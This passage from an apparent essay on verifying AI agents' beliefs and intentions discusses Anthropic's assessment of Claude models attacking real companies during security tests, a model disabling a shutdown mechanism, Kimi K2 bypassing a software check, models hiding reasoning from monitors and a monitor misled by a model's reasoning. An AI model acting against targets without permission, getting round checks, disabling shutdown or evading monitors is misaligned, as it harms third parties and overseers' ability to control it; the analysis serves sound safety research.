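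In July, Anthropic had described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, since the models appeared to have believed that their targets were part of a simulation. That would make the harm accidental. In September the company withdrew this account, saying it should not have relied "solely on what Claude said it believed". Its new assessment depends on what each model had reason to believe and on what would have stopped it:

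| Model | What it wrote about its target | What made it hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Only a flat statement that the target was real |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | Recognising the company, but in only 5.5% of re-runs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was taking part in the exercise | Signs that it had no permission |

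To find out what Mythos 5 could have known, the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, so the model could recognise the signs. During the incident, however, it clearly read the evidence as real at only about 1% of its steps. At 72% of its steps it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and at the remaining 27% it did not consider whether the evidence was real.

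The researchers also went back to the moment before the model committed to a harmful plan, added signs that the internet was real, and let it continue many times. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%. When they added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet, it never went ahead by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

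Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real, so more evidence of this made almost no difference. It acted against the target in 69% of unmodified re-runs and in 67% of re-runs that included a record showing a long-established business. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero. Its belief that it had permission was the one that mattered, and it almost never questioned that belief. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

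Anthropic concluded that the models were biased in their reasoning, reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and reckless, willing to pursue the task even if this could do harm. The company found no goals beyond the assigned task. It was least concerned about the fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon the test, but the command for doing so did not work.

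The rule against knowingly causing harm, B(φ → F bad) → ¬I φ, does not cover biased reasoning, because an agent that talks itself into believing that its target is simulated satisfies the rule. To apply the rule, someone also has to decide what B means for such a system. The assessment lists "What does it mean for a model to hold a belief?" among the questions on which the company's researchers sometimes disagreed.

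### A small agent surrounded by learned parts

One approach is to keep important decisions out of the neural network. Fisher told MIRI that the aim was to make the rational agent as small as possible, because verifying a very large one is probably infeasible. Separate planning modules would produce plans, and the agent would choose among them. Fisher hoped that a logical language could express in 1,000 rules, or even 100, what might take 100,000 nodes in a neural network.

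Dennis's 2022 paper *Verifying autonomous systems* shows how a proof can run through several such modules. A rescue rover has one agent that selects targets, another that carries out plans, and a separate route planner. To show that the rover heads for its charger when it needs to, the designers break the requirement into four parts:

1. If the plan agent believes that the battery is low and the charger is not the current goal, it sends a recharge message.
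2. If the goal agent believes that a recharge is needed, it makes the charger the target.
3. Every route that the planner suggests includes the current target.
4. If the plan agent believes that the charger is the goal and has a route there, it tells the control system to follow the route.

A model checker can examine the agents' beliefs and actions. For the third part, the researchers modelled the planner's algorithm and proved the property in Event-B, a formal method for software design. A neural network planner would have no comparable algorithm to model, but a few lines of ordinary code could reject any route that left out the target.

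The 2025 survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* reviews attempts to combine learned models with BDI agents. A language model could support such an agent as a sensor, turning "Could you come over when you have a moment?" into the belief "requested", or as a planner, writing new plans. Luckcuck and colleagues expect their design to work for systems that learn new plans, provided that the agent and the component that explains its decisions can both read those plans. But a proof in AJPF covers only the program that was checked, so a designer would have to verify each new plan before use or let the language model choose only among plans already verified.

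In this design, "B requested" is an exact statement about the agent, and the uncertainty is about whether the language model understood the person. Similarly, in a security test, a designer could prove that the agent never acts against a machine unless it believes "in_scope", but the proof would be of little use if a language model supplied that belief. Opus 4.7 took the real company to be in scope because it could reach the company's site and the name matched. A safer design would make "in_scope" true only for machines on a list written by the organisers, but none of the four sets of instructions contained such a list.

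However, a small agent can handle only the kinds of decision its programmers foresaw. People use language models largely because the models can take on tasks nobody has planned for. Each test run involved 10 to 34 hours of such work.

### Intention as a reason for acting

The other answer is to define intention so that it applies to any system whose behaviour we can test. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) argue that BDI frameworks are unsuitable for assessing learned systems because they usually treat intention as basic and do not combine easily with statistical learning. Under their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if an alternative action would be at least as good for it as the one it chose, were the alternative guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

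In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose that the payout is worth 100 to Bob, that the garage is worth 30, and that he doesn't care about the car:

| Guaranteed even if Bob does nothing | Value of doing nothing | Value of burning the garage | Did he intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 70 | |
| The payout | 100 | 70 | Yes |
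| The destruction of the car | 0 | 70 | No |

Bob would not set fire to the garage if he were going to get the money anyway, so the money is his reason for the fire. He would still set the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

The formal version uses a structural causal influence model, a graph whose arrows show which variables influence which. Some variables are chance events, one is the agent's decision, and others measure how much the agent values the result. Let π be the agent's policy, its rule for choosing, and let π′ be an alternative. The agent intends the outcomes in a set Y if

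E[value of π] ≤ E[value of π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set satisfies this. E stands for the expected value according to the agent's own picture of the world. The definition uses sets because an agent can have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Someone may give to charity to help people, to impress friends and to save tax, and keep the money if only one of these applied. The condition that no smaller set will do excludes by-products such as the charity's newsletter.

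Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the graph has a path from its decision, through that outcome, to something it values. Steps towards a goal can therefore count as intended: for example, a robot that resists being switched off in order to fetch coffee intends to stay on.

The definition also gives a sensible result for the dentist's patient. She would stay at home if she could have the filling without the visit, but she would still go if she expected the pain at home too, so she intends the filling and not the pain. Like Rao and Georgeff's solution, the definition relies on situations that she may think impossible. But it specifies which situations to consider, whereas their axioms left the choice to the modeller.

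An agent can still do harm knowingly without intending it in this sense. Bob knew the car would burn. The Claude models wanted the hidden information, and the harm to other companies was probably a by-product. A designer who checked only for intended harm could approve all of these agents, so a safety requirement also needs the belief operator.

Fisher's 30-second requirement raises another difficulty, because the robot has to intend its reply before it gives one. Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future. A tester could adapt the idea by pausing the robot after it has heard the request and telling it that a colleague has already answered. If the robot then drops its plan to speak, this is evidence that it had intended to get the person an answer.

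### Testing trained systems

The value of each option to a trained system is usually unknown, so Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural definition. The tester fixes an outcome and sees whether the system changes what it does. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent makes the best possible choice whenever an outcome is fixed, and prefers its usual policy to the alternative only when the usual policy is strictly better.

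They first apply the test to two agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the right-hand end of each level. One agent had only seen the coin there during training. When researchers put the coin in front of it, it kept going to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not by itself its reason for going there. The other agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it, so it intended to get the coin.

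The language model they tested was GPT-4:

| Situation | Outcome fixed by the tester | What GPT-4 did |
|---|---|---|
| A user with a suspected heart attack asks about aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | Stopped urging the user to call for help and recommended aspirin |
| GPT-4 has the goal of making the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | Stopped hinting |
| The same | The user says "apple" | Went on hinting at a banana |

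By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help and to say "banana", but not to say "apple".

In another test that went wrong, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did so. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed when the outcome was fixed, so by the definition it had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations: the extra sentence named the explosive, so it may have told GPT-4 what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm relative to being helpful. Either way, the tester meant to change only the outcome but also changed something inside the model.

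Anthropic's experiments test beliefs in the same way, by changing the evidence and watching the behaviour. They also show that this approach can reveal a belief only if the agent would act differently without it. Opus 4.7's actions showed that it believed it had permission, because it mostly held back when the evidence indicated that it didn't. Mythos 5 behaved much the same whether the evidence pointed to a real target or a simulated one, so its actions reveal little about which it believed the target to be.

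### Telling a mistake from a choice

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind their most serious incidents, according to The Decoder. Researchers have begun to call such work model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* divides harmful actions into mistakes, where the system did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment, where it knew it was acting against the user's intent. The post reviews ten alarming cases that had innocent explanations. In one, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism for shutting them down because they were unsure which of two instructions took priority. They stopped disabling it once the researchers made the priority clear.

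The post's main example is Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese language model that had to add an automatic check to some software. Existing errors in the software blocked its work, and in 13% of runs it got round the check instead of fixing them. The investigators tested several explanations by what each predicted:

| If the model | Then | Result |
|---|---|---|
| wanted to avoid the work | it should cheat less when there are fewer errors | It did |
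| thought that it should leave the errors alone | it should sometimes give that advice when asked about someone else's case | It never did |
| knew that the user would disapprove | it should choose a narrower review of its work after cheating | It never did |

They concluded that the model was lazy and found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warned that the review might not have been a good test. They wrote that "Behavior underdetermines motivation", since many motives can lead to the same action. They also mention that a model may be "split-brained", with a belief that is present at one point in its text but not at another. A designer would then have to label the system's beliefs at each step of a run instead of once for the whole system.

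Investigators get many of their hypotheses from the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This evidence is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when told to, can better control what their reasoning shows.

Investigators can also look inside the network. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. Mythos 5 had called its surroundings simulated at 234 steps, and at 44 of these the tool's output described the surroundings as real. The company treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce unfounded descriptions.

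### What an imperfect detector does to a guarantee

When an agent's beliefs and intentions are explicit in its program, the combined model checker of Konur and colleagues can take its belief and intention labels from there. For a learned system, the labels have to come from a detector, which might use visible reasoning, internal activity or behavioural tests. The checker treats every label as correct, so somebody has to work out separately how the detector's errors affect the result.

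Suppose that people make 1,000 requests to a robot, and that a detector reports in 800 cases that the robot came to believe it had received the request. If we assume that the detector is 95% accurate, the true figure depends on what "95% accurate" means:

| Meaning of "95% accurate" | How often the robot really believed it |
|---|---|
| Wrong in 50 of the 1,000 cases, always by reporting a belief that was not there | 75% |
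| Right in 95% of the cases where it reports a belief | At least 76% |
| Misses 5% of real beliefs, and reports a belief in 5% of cases without one | 83.3% |
| Wrong in 50 of the 1,000 cases, always by missing a real belief | 85% |

In the third row, if b is the true share, the detector reports a belief in 0.95b + 0.05(1 − b) of cases. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives b = 0.75/0.9, or about 0.833.

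If the designer knows only that the detector is wrong in 5% of cases, the 80% guarantee falls to 75%. To be sure of 80%, the designer would need to see the label in at least 85% of cases. Adding a detector for intention with the same error rate would lower the guarantee to 70% and raise the required figure to 90%.

These figures treat each request as a single yes-or-no case, but when a requirement has a deadline, the detector runs many times before it, and any run can be wrong. Suppose the detector runs once a second and, at each step, has an independent 5% chance of reporting a belief the robot does not have. For a robot that never registers anything, the probability of at least one false report within 30 seconds is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 78.5%. A robot that registered only one request in ten would pass the 80% requirement, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.785 is about 0.81.

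The designer could count a belief as present only after three reports of it in a row. False reports would then let the deaf robot pass in fewer than 0.4% of cases. But this works only if the errors are independent, and the errors in a long run may share a cause. When Anthropic tried one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the system to treat the targets as simulated. Without that reasoning, the system flagged about 50%.

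To measure error rates, testers need cases in which they know the right answer. The post on model forensics suggests a way to create them. Testers ask a model to repay a friend, but give it secret instructions to send the money to someone whose address differs by one letter. They then take a run in which a model without those instructions repaid the friend, and change the address throughout. Both records now show a payment to the wrong person, but a good detector should recognize that only the first model knew it was paying the wrong person.

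Error rates from short tests like this may not apply to a robot that has been working all day. Copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the evidence as coming from real systems when they saw it piece by piece, but the model itself hardly ever did so in the middle of its task. Testers would therefore have to measure the detector's errors in runs as long as the ones where they plan to rely on it.
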